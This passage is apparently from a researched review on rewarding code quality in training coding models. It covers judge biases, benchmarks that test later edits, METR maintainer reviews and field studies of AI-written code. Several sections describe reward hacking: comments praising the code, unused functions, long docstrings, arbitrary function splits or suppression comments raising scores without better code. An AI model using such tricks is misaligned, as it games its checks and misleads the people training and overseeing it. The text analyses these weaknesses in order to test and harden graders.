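Paul and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter version only on correctness pairs. It scored 62.34% on readability and maintainability, so a reward model trained on correctness is a poor substitute for one trained on quality. AceCodeRM-32B, an earlier reward model for code, scored 46.36%, worse than guessing. With training on all five criteria, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.06% when the prompt named the one criterion to judge, and 82.52% when it listed all five.

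Models that wrote out their scores as text did especially badly, with R3-Qwen3-14B getting only 24.95%. A score so far below 50% suggests many ties, which presumably count as errors, and Paul and colleagues partly blame the low resolution of written scores. Ties are also a problem for GRPO, because a group of working programs with equal scores gives the model no training signal about quality.

### Comments, names, length and order

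Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether superficial edits change a judge's verdict. They took 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one right and one wrong solution per problem, and asked six models whether each solution was correct. They then made edits that left the program's behaviour unchanged, such as adding the comment "correct code" or replacing variable names with 24 random letters. For four of the judges, these are the shares of wrong Python programs that they accepted:

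| Judge | Original | "Correct code" comment | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 18.1% |

Comments could also make a judge reject correct code. When Moon and colleagues added comments that misdescribed the task, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. Adding eight unused functions, which made the Python programs about six times as long, raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of wrong programs from 36.5% to 53%.

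These results come from old models judging correctness, so they are only indirect evidence about quality judges. A readability judge should lower its score for random names, but it has no good reason to reward a comment that praises the code or a function that nothing calls. A separate test would be needed to find out whether current quality judges do so.

As a remedy, Moon and colleagues had Gemini write test cases before giving its verdict. The average shift caused by the edits fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points for wrong programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 for correct ones. Accuracy on the original code also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. This remedy has no obvious equivalent for readability, since test cases can't distinguish readable programs from unreadable ones. A trainer could strip out comments before the judge sees the code, but then the judge couldn't grade them.

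When a judge compares two programs directly, the order in which it sees them can also cause errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges pairs of answers to coding tasks and varied only the prompt. Cues that favoured one position raised accuracy when the better answer was there and lowered it when it wasn't. Adding distracting material cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test generation from 77.46% to 62.51%. One general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time.

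Zhao and colleagues recommend judging each pair of programs in both orders as a control. A judge that always chooses the first program will then give conflicting verdicts, which the trainer can discard or count as a tie. But the control requires many more judge calls during training. Eight programs form 28 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls, compared with eight for grading each program once.

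Length bias could also affect training, as with the unused functions. Kadam cites research on reinforcement learning from human feedback in which longer responses accounted for most of the increase in reward. That research wasn't about code quality, but a reward model with the same bias would favour long programs. A linter penalty tends to favour short programs, but it might not offset this bias, because a long, useless docstring could raise the judge's score without adding any linter findings.

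### How FrontierCode checks its rubrics

Cognition looks for weaknesses in its grading criteria before using them. Each task's author plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a passing score with a bad solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one, to check whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Four more solutions are meant to cover the range of scores from 0% to 100%. Cognition also has Devin look for further loopholes. The rubrics use tests and commands wherever possible, and a language model judges qualities such as readability and idiomatic code.

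This is a stronger procedure than asking a judge for a single score, but there is little published evidence on how well the model-graded items work. Lu and colleagues claim that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Elsewhere, the announcement claims 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", which is broader because misclassifications also include good solutions that a benchmark rejects. Both claims are Cognition's own. The announcement includes no figure for how often the language-model grader agrees with maintainers on readability or style, so good agreement is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

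Criteria about the code can't close every loophole. For example, a solution copied from an online source could satisfy every item in the rubric. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that gives zero to runs flagged for consulting online sources that contain the solution.

The time needed to write rubrics like these is another obstacle to using them in training. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of FrontierCode's 150 tasks. At that rate, rubrics for the 2,038 maintainability training tasks in REAL, the Mypy experiment, would take about 81,500 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. Language models could write the rubrics instead, but in Paul and colleagues' tests, models that proposed their own criteria had even more trouble scoring code than other text-writing judges.

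### Using quality graders in training

Cognition presents FrontierCode as a benchmark and offers to evaluate other developers' models on it. The company doesn't disclose in the announcement whether it uses the tasks, or similar rubrics, to train its own models.

*A Note on the Code Quality Score System* describes a Meta system built on two Llama 3 models, one that finds quality problems in code and one that critiques model-written code reviews. Hand-written rules filter out wrong answers. Meta trained the models with fine-tuning and offline reinforcement learning, and the paper's abstract describes the system as a tool for developers, not as a reward for a model that writes code. Developers reported a 60% helpfulness rate. That may be good enough for advice, but a model trained on the same comments would also learn from the unhelpful ones.

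Published work that uses learned scores to train coding models has often had aims other than code quality. Masud and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO (2025), which rewards a model for the quality of its reasoning, but only if the resulting program passes its tests. They also describe DeepSWE, an agent trained on test results, which uses a learned verifier to choose between finished patches. Neither example shows whether training with a readability rubric produces code that people find easier to read.

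As with linter rewards, a gate like the one in Posterior-GRPO would protect correctness, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit a judge's biases. The easiest tricks are the most likely to spread, such as adding a comment, which takes a few tokens and can't break a test.

Larger reward models seem to resist known tricks better. Paul and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of right and wrong programs altered in ways meant to fool a judge. The largest Themis model chose the right program in 81% to 83% of cases, depending on the language, compared with 72% to 75% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 50% to 53% for the smallest. But they tested only tricks chosen in advance, and did not train a code-writing model against Themis. A model in training can find tricks that work on its particular judge, and it gets many more attempts.

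A trainer can easily test for some of these weaknesses. Before training, they can add an empty compliment, a pointless docstring or an unused function to a few hundred working programs and see whether the judge's scores rise. They should repeat the test during training with whatever patterns are becoming more common in the model's code, because a judge that passed at the start may fail later as the model writes more of the programs it overrates. People should also compare some of the programs whose scores have risen most.

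## Benchmarks that score code by how well it survives later changes

A linter or a judge grades a program as it stands, but maintainability depends on what happens when somebody changes it. A more direct test is to request a change and see whether it succeeds. Sjøberg and colleagues hired professional developers to make the changes, which is far too slow and expensive for scoring thousands of programs. Recent benchmarks use coding agents instead.

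### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains programming problems that an agent solves in three to eight stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. The second checkpoint adds two more languages, the third adds searching by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds another three languages. An agent that tied its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it.

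At each checkpoint the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the conversation that produced that code. The specification describes only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent has to choose the internal design. The tests are hidden. A strict pass requires the code to pass the tests for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones.

TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality* describes an earlier version of the benchmark, with 20 problems, 93 checkpoints and a best strict pass rate of 17.2%. The later version has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints, and the best model, GPT 5.5, strictly passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. Without the tests from earlier checkpoints, it passed 28.1%. So in nearly half the cases where it met all the new requirements, the program failed an older one. None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem.

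These results don't show that bad design caused the failures. Later requirements may be harder, and the benchmark doesn't give the agent a better-designed version of the same program for comparison.

### Erosion and verbosity are proxies too

Orlanski and colleagues also measure the code itself. Their first measure, structural erosion, gives each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

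Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with complexity above 10. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Suppose a program has one function with complexity 12 and 36 lines, and four functions with complexity 3 and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72 and each small one has a mass of 3 × √9 = 9, so erosion is 72/108, or 0.67. Splitting the large function at an arbitrary point could leave two functions with complexities of 6 and 7, which would reduce erosion to 0. A model trained to reduce erosion could therefore learn the same useless splits as one trained on cyclomatic complexity. The nested parcel function, with complexity 4, already has an erosion of 0.

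Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python repositories:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The gap is large, but its exact size doesn't mean much. The agents wrote new command-line tools and small services, which may naturally put much of their branching in one function, while many of the repositories are mature libraries. Some of the 137 patterns also came from wasteful code written by agents, so they are likely to flag agents' code more often than people's.

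A bigger problem is that erosion barely predicts whether the next change will succeed. Orlanski and colleagues correlated several measures of the code with the pass rate and cost at the next checkpoint:

| Measure of the current code | Next pass rate | Next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
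| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Line count does best on both, as it did in much of the research on human maintenance. This may be partly because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, where the tasks may also be harder. But erosion also tends to rise over a run, yet it predicts almost nothing.

An experiment with instructions points the same way. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models an "anti-slop" prompt that lists kinds of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid:

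| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict passes | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |

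The prompt greatly improved both quality scores, whereas the general request for maintainable code in Kadam's experiment increased linter findings. A list of specific patterns is easier to follow than a general request, and it probably overlaps with what the verbosity score counts. In most cases the code started out better but still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint.

Despite the better quality scores, the anti-slop prompt did not help any of the three models pass more checkpoints, which it should have done if low erosion made code easier to extend. One model passed the same number and the other two passed fewer. This is only weak evidence that the prompt does harm, because the largest drop, for GPT 5.5, was 11 checkpoints out of 196, and the prompt may have distracted the model from the task.

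### Repeated steps towards a later version

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from code that people wrote. Each of its 100 tasks uses two versions of a real Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents must turn the older version into one that passes the newer version's tests. An "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, which a "programmer" agent then implements without running the tests. This cycle repeats up to 20 times. The benchmark has since grown, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a release with 226 tasks.

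After each cycle, the benchmark counts how many tests the code passes (n) and compares this with the count for the old version (n₀) and the new one (n₁):

a = (n − n₀) / (n₁ − n₀) if n is at least n₀, and (n − n₀) / n₀ otherwise

A score of 1 means that the agents have closed the whole gap, and −1 means that they have broken every test that used to pass. The final score, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over the cycles:

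EvoScore = Σ γⁱ aᵢ / Σ γⁱ

With γ above 1, later cycles count for more. Suppose the old version passes 80 tests and the new one passes 100. One agent's code passes 98, then 92, then 86, as each cycle breaks something. Another agent's code passes 86, then 92, then 98. Both average 0.6 when γ is 1, but when γ is 2 the first scores 0.47 and the second 0.73.

Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided this in more than half.

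Chen and colleagues treat EvoScore as a measure of maintainability because, they argue, badly structured code will slow an agent down in later cycles. But every cycle has the same final version as its target, so the process is closer to many attempts at one big change than to a series of unforeseen changes. An agent that passes every test in the first cycle gets a perfect score without having to build on its own code. Models also rank in largely the same order by EvoScore as by the number of tasks they eventually finished, which suggests that the score mostly reflects general ability.

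Chen and colleagues compared the models' successful solutions with the human versions. Fifteen of the 20 models beat the human code more often than not on Pylint's score, but all 20 lost to it on the Maintainability Index. They conclude that the models write code that is superficially clean but too complex. For single functions, however, Improta and colleagues found that AI-written code had the better index. The index is a poor basis for either conclusion if its results depend this much on the setting.

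### One model to edit everyone's code

The benchmark in *MaintainCoder*, called MaintainBench, deals with differences in ability by keeping the editor fixed. One system writes a program, and then the same model, GPT-4o-mini, modifies every system's program to meet a changed requirement. The changes extend what the program does, alter its inputs or outputs, replace a data structure, or add error handling. In principle, maintenance cost is a sum over all future changes:

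M(C₀) = E[Σ γⁱ × cost of changing Cᵢ into Cᵢ₊₁]

where C₀ is the first program and γ now makes later changes count for less. To save computation and reduce random variation, the benchmark keeps only the first change and averages over several possible ones.

The table compares plain GPT-4o-mini with two systems built on it. MapCoder is an earlier system of cooperating agents, and MaintainCoder adds a planning stage that chooses a modular design. The last column is the share of changed tasks for which at least one of five attempts passed:

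| Problems | System | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Passed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | GPT-4o-mini | 57.8 | 6.06 | 24.2% |
| CodeContests | MapCoder | 66.1 | 7.32 | 25.0% |
| CodeContests | MaintainCoder | 65.8 | 2.68 | 32.6% |
| xCodeEval | GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 6.44 | 23.4% |
| xCodeEval | MapCoder | 63.6 | 8.15 | 15.6% |
| xCodeEval | MaintainCoder | 60.5 | 2.72 | 27.3% |

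MapCoder has a better Maintainability Index than plain GPT-4o-mini on both sets of problems, but its complexity is worse. This can happen even though complexity is part of the index, because each extra point of complexity lowers the index by at most 0.23. On xCodeEval, MapCoder ranks first on the index but last on how well its code survives the changes.

Cyclomatic complexity puts the three systems in the right order on xCodeEval, but it fails when the underlying model changes. On APPS, another set of problems, DeepSeek-V3 wrote more complex programs than GPT-4o-mini (7.59 against 5.10), yet 59.5% of its tasks passed after the change, compared with 35.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The likely reason is that DeepSeek-V3 solved more of the original problems, 66% against 44%. An editor given a broken program has to repair it as well as change it, so success after a change partly measures whether the first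 program worked.

MaintainBench also measures how much of the program the editor had to change. Using this percentage as a reward would be risky, because a model could lower it by padding its programs. On APPS, MaintainCoder's programs needed changes equal to 29% of their length, against 140% for plain GPT-4o-mini. But MaintainCoder's programs had slightly more changed lines, 19 against 17, so they must have been several times longer to start with.

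### The same change on human and agent code

A cleaner comparison gives the same agent the same task twice, starting from code by different authors. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of certain functions from real projects and had an agent write new ones, keeping only cases where the new code passed all the existing tests. The agent then tried to resolve a real issue in the project, once starting from its own code and once from the original human code.

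Across four models and four benchmarks, the agents usually did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. When the two attempts had different outcomes, the one built on human code succeeded 64% of the time. Differences in the usual metrics for the first version (cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and line count) had no detectable link with which attempt succeeded. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, for example by returning an empty value where the human version raised an error.

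Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached a different conclusion using sequences of three real changes. Over 1,996 pairs of runs, agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on the developers'. But in 68% of those pairs, the agent's code was already failing hidden tests from an earlier task. In the remaining pairs, the success rate on the new task was 1.4 points lower (95% interval from 4.0 points lower to 1.1 points higher). Pan and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from inherited failures, and that agent code that passes the earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' code.

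That interval is still consistent with a real disadvantage. The remaining pairs are also those where the agent had done well so far, so their tasks are probably easier, and the typical change in the benchmark is only 17 lines. Patel and colleagues found their largest loss on a benchmark with longer edits across several files.

The two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both trace much of the trouble to what the earlier code does, and neither found that complexity or length made the next task fail. For example, a function that returns an empty value where it used to raise an error behaves differently, even if every existing test still passes. If that holds more generally, a trainer who wants later changes to succeed may gain more from better tests than from a complexity term in the reward. The results are weaker evidence about readability, because no person had to read the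 code.

### The cost of ten later changes

Success on later changes could in principle be the training reward. If a trainer used GRPO with eight programs per task and followed each program through ten successive changes, each task would require 88 agent runs, compared with eight for a reward based on tests. At the $1.51 per checkpoint that GPT 5.5 cost on SlopCodeBench, each task would cost about $133 instead of $12, and a single pass through a training set the size of REAL's (2,038 tasks) would cost about $270,000. A laboratory running its own model would pay less than these retail prices, but rewarding success on later changes would still cost 11 times as much as rewarding test results.

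Spending more money can't easily shorten the wait for a reward, because the ten changes have to happen in order, each starting from the result of the last. At GPT 5.5's average of six minutes per checkpoint, the reward for the first program arrives after more than an hour, whereas a linter takes seconds.

Stopping after one change, as MaintainBench does, reduces the 88 runs to 16, but some harm appears only later. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, building on the agent's own code lowered the score by an average of 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third.

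### Which decision to blame

When code fails after a series of changes, the cause may be a poor early design or a careless mistake in a later change. If the trainer gives the whole series one reward, GRPO treats every token in it alike, so a bug at the end penalizes a good design at the beginning. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an account of designing rewards for coding agents, lists assigning credit over long tasks as an unsolved problem.

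One workaround is to train only on the first program and have a frozen model make all the changes. The same model then makes the same changes to every program in the group, so any consistent difference in survival comes from the first program. But the random differences remain large. Suppose each change succeeds 90% of the time on a well-designed program and 85% of the time on a poorly designed one. The chance of surviving all ten changes is 35% for the first and 20% for the second. If the trainer runs the sequence once per program, the better design wins 28% of the time, the worse one wins 13%, and they tie 59%. Repeating the sequence would give a more reliable ranking, but each repeat would add ten runs per program.

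### Which changes to request

The ranking also depends on which changes the trainer requests, since each of the two parcel functions is easier to change than the other for some requests. Pan and colleagues found a related effect in real projects. When an agent's earlier change had touched the functions that the next task needed, the next task was more likely to succeed and took fewer tokens.

A model trained on a narrow set of changes could learn to prepare for those changes in particular. Error handling is one of MaintainBench's four kinds of change, so a model trained on that benchmark might fill its first programs with unrequested error handlers. Taking changes from the histories of many real projects, as SWE-CI does, would make the changes harder to anticipate, though even those histories include only the changes that people happened to need.

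### When the editor is too good

A strong editor can extend even bad code. If it succeeds at 99% of changes whatever the design, all eight programs survive all ten changes in 45% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. In most of the others, exactly one program fails by chance, and GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65. If the editor is very weak, nearly all programs fail whatever their design, and a rare survivor gets a large positive advantage by chance. The trainer needs an editor whose success depends on the design, and that editor may have to change as the model being trained improves.

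Code that is easy for an agent to change may still be hard for people to change. An agent can instantly search a whole repository for copies of the handling fee, so duplication might barely affect the reward, while a person could easily miss a copy. Patel and colleagues left out human editors because recruiting enough developers would have been impractical, and a trainer would face the same problem on a larger scale.

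No known published experiment from 2026 trains a model on how well its code survives later changes, although laboratories don't disclose everything they try. The measure is much more practical as a held-out test of some other reward. A trainer could take a model from before and after training on a linter reward, have both versions write the same programs, keep the tasks where both pass their tests, and have the same agent make the same changes to each version's code. This would still take many runs. Pan and colleagues' 1,996 pairs gave a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points on the success rate, so 200 similar pairs would give about 5 points, nearly as large as the whole effect they measured.

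## Maintainers' verdicts and records of deployed coding agents

Benchmarks based on later changes leave out the people who decide whether a project accepts the code. In most open-source projects, an author submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the project or asks for revisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run two studies of whether agents' changes would pass this review.

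### Passing the tests and passing review

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The same issues had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent never saw the tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and these were the problems in those four:

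| Problem | Pull requests affected |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote too few tests | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 3 of 4 |
| Linting, formatting or typing errors | 3 of 4 |
| Verbose, brittle or hard-to-read code | 2 of 4 |
| Wrong core behaviour | 1 of 4 |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four pull requests. Much of that work would be adding things the agent had left out. A linter in the reward would directly address only the third row. But the sample is very small, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

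For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues with tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. They were not told who or what had written any of the patches.

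The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR's counts imply that about 56% of the agents' attempts passed the tests, and that only about 21% both passed and satisfied a maintainer. Dividing the 21% by 68%, to adjust for maintainers' strictness and inconsistency, raises it to about 31%. METR puts the remaining gap between the two rates at 24 percentage points and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

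The 68% is based on 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals don't include. If the true figure were 55%, the agents' adjusted score would be 38%, and if it were 81%, the score would be 26%. Both scores are well below 56%, so there is still a gap, though its size is uncertain.

The comparison between human developers and agents is uneven. Developers can usually revise a patch after review, while the agents had one attempt. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a problem in all four passing patches in the earlier study. METR doesn't claim that the agents can't write acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems.

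Maintainers chose a main reason for rejecting each patch. Some patches didn't resolve the issue, some broke other code, and some were too verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only the last group is about code quality rather than correctness. Better tests could catch many of the other problems without any quality term in the reward.

Newer models did somewhat better. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many attempts went from failing the tests to having only quality problems. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on about as many tasks as Opus 4 (61 against 60), but METR found it substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

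These models are now at least a year old. According to Kadam, the leading system had passed 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. If METR's review were repeated on the same tasks, the results would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI has warned that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated. A model that had memorized the original human patch could reproduce its style as well as its behaviour.

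### Projects that adopted Cursor

A review of single patches can't show what happens to a project whose developers use an agent for months. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file, and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that never added one.

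Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed over the same months. Suppose warnings rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in the adopting projects and from 1,000 to 1,150 in the others. Warnings in the adopting projects would probably have risen to about 1,150 anyway, so the estimated effect of adoption is 1,500/1,150, or about 30% more warnings. This assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without adoption. They did so before adoption, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

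| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| SonarQube warnings | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |
| Total cognitive complexity | +41.6% |

The extra output came almost entirely in the first two months. Warnings and complexity stayed higher throughout the six months that the researchers plotted.

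Those two measures are totals for the whole codebase, so they tend to rise as a project grows. In a second analysis that modelled this growth more closely, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher (95% interval roughly 3% to 16%). Most of the increase in warnings therefore seems to come from having more code. A larger codebase is still more work to maintain, but the 30% figure isn't evidence that each line got worse.

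He and colleagues also tested whether the two measures predict slower development, which would make them more useful as proxies. Projects with higher complexity added fewer lines the following month. The paper reports that doubling complexity cuts the lines added by 64.5%, but its coefficient of −0.718 implies a cut of 39% (2 to the power −0.718 is 0.61). Dropping the minus sign gives the published figure. Even 39% would be a large effect, but a team may also add fewer lines because it is simplifying its code or has finished the main features.

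### Findings in AI-authored commits

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected 302,600 GitHub commits whose metadata named one of five AI assistants, and ran static analyzers on the affected files before and after each commit. They counted a finding as introduced by the commit if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one finding. Of the 484,366 findings, 89% were code smells. The most common was an error handler that catches every kind of error. In one example, Claude Code wrote a handler that silently ignored any failure to load a file, and the project fixed it within hours. Such handlers are a plausible maintenance problem, since Patel and colleagues found that changes in error handling helped predict which agent-written code would cause trouble later.

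The same commits introduced 432,748 code smells and fixed 439,817, a net reduction of 7,069. That difference is too small to show that the assistants tidied the code overall, partly because the two counts follow different rules. A new smell counted only if it was on a changed line, but an old one counted as fixed whenever it disappeared, even if the assistant had simply deleted the code around it.

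Liu and colleagues reported that 22.7% of the introduced findings were still in the latest version of the project. The share was 21.3% for findings less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, so older findings weren't noticeably more likely to have disappeared. The researchers didn't compare this with human commits because many developers use AI without recording it, which makes purely human commits hard to identify. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether 22.7% is better or worse than normal.

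### Measuring quality with the tools in question

Both field studies depend on static analyzers, so using them as evidence for a static-analysis reward is circular. If a trainer added SonarQube to the reward and the model learned to silence warnings with suppression comments, the field data would show an improvement.

He et al. question their own complexity measures, because researchers designed such metrics for human-written code and it's an open question whether the metrics penalize the right things in code from a model. The earlier evidence on human-maintained software makes this more than a theoretical worry, since complexity metrics often added little to a line count.

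Analyzer counts can still help researchers find functions to inspect, such as those where complexity has risen even after allowing for size. To find out whether the rise matters, researchers need a held-out measure, such as reviewers' decisions or the time later changes take.

### Review at 700 companies

A 2026 study by Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton includes data on reviewers' behaviour. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, it covers more than 700 companies and 700,000 employees from 2021 to March 2026, and uses difference-in-differences based on when each company adopted AI tools. After companies adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which teams completed planned work items didn't change significantly.

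TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The share of pull requests in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%.

Pull requests could wait longer because reviewers have more of them to handle, even if code quality hasn't changed. The number of pull requests rose by 23% and the share of employees doing reviews by 14%, so each reviewer had about 8% more work. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time to get through is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If u rose by the same 8%, from 0.80 to 0.863, the average time would rise by 46%, enough to account for almost all of the delay.

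AI agents may also account for some of the rise in comments. UA.News' *Study*, another press account, reports that they left 23.3% of all review comments as of March 2026. If the 35% increase includes those comments, and agents left almost none before, human comments rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.04).

The near doubling in requested changes is the hardest of these results to explain by volume alone, and it fits METR's finding that agents' first attempts often need revision. But reviewers may request changes because of a bug, a missing test or a misunderstanding of the task. The press accounts don't break the requests down by reason, so it is unknown how many concerned readability.

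### Evidence that AI-assisted code is no harder to change

The best evidence against a decline in maintainability comes from the second stage of *Echoes of AI*, a 2025 experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues. New developers, working without AI, extended programs that the first group had written with or without AI assistants. They took slightly less time on average to extend the AI-assisted code, but the difference was not significant.

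This result avoids the circularity because the outcome is the time people spent on a real change, and it avoids some of the problems of the field studies because everyone worked on the same task. But it covers only one small Java application and one round of extension. The developers in the first stage could also correct the assistant as they went, while METR's agents worked alone. The two results could both be right if a developer's supervision removes most of the faults that maintainers objected to.

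When Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, announced a preliminary version of their study, it said code quality didn't seem to be suffering. That version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. The later figures on requested changes make this assessment look too optimistic, at least for agents that write and submit code by themselves.

Kadam compared thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code, which also suggests that the problem may be shrinking. The evidence comes from benchmarks, though, and no maintainer reviewed the code as part of a real project.

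### Is the training reward to blame?

He and colleagues suggest that models may write overly complex code because their training puts passing tests ahead of readability. Their data and the rejections in METR's study are consistent with that explanation. But neither study observed how any model was trained, and laboratories rarely disclose their training rewards in detail.

A reward based only on tests could make code worse by favouring ugly habits that help programs pass, or it could fail to improve the model's existing habits. The experiment with REAL supports the second explanation, since training on tests alone barely changed how often the two larger models wrote code that Mypy accepted. The remedy might be the same in both cases.

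Training data could explain these habits. Kadam describes quality problems at every stage from GitHub Copilot in 2021 to the agents of 2026. The first Copilot ran on Codex, which had learned mainly by predicting published code. Its faults can't have come from reinforcement learning on tests, so at least some of the quality problems predate the reward now suspected of causing them.

Prompts matter because an agent may not know what a project expects. A scikit-learn maintainer has learned from years of decisions about naming, documentation and error handling, while the agent gets an issue and a copy of the code. If its patch breaks an unwritten convention, the agent may not have had the information it needed to follow it.

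Users also decide how much bad code gets merged. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 agent pull requests. A single developer did all the reviewing and fixing in 78.9% of them. Projects merged about 81% of pull requests with one reviewer and about 80% of those with several. METR's maintainers would have accepted fewer than 40% of the patches that passed the tests. The settings differ in many ways; for example, ordinary users can fix a patch before merging it. Still, the contrast suggests that some projects accept code that a stricter one would send back.

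AI tools could also add faults by increasing the number of commits. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimates that successive AI tools raised the number of commits by a cumulative 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. If one commit in ten has a fault with or without the tools, a developer who makes 2.8 times as many commits also adds 2.8 times as many faults.

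The existing studies rule out some of these explanations for their own results. METR's maintainers judged one patch at a time, with no user involved, so neither volume nor careless users can explain the rejections, though training, data or prompts still could. In the Cursor study, codebase growth accounts for most of the extra warnings, but the 9% increase in complexity that growth doesn't explain could come from the models, the prompts or the developers.

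To isolate the effect of the reward, a laboratory could save a copy of a model before reinforcement learning on tests, then give both versions the same tasks and prompts. Maintainers would compare pairs of working patches without knowing which version wrote which. If they preferred the earlier version's code, training on tests had made quality worse. If they saw no difference and disliked both, the cause would lie in the data or the prompts. A third copy, trained on the same tasks with a quality term added to the reward, would show whether changing the reward helps.

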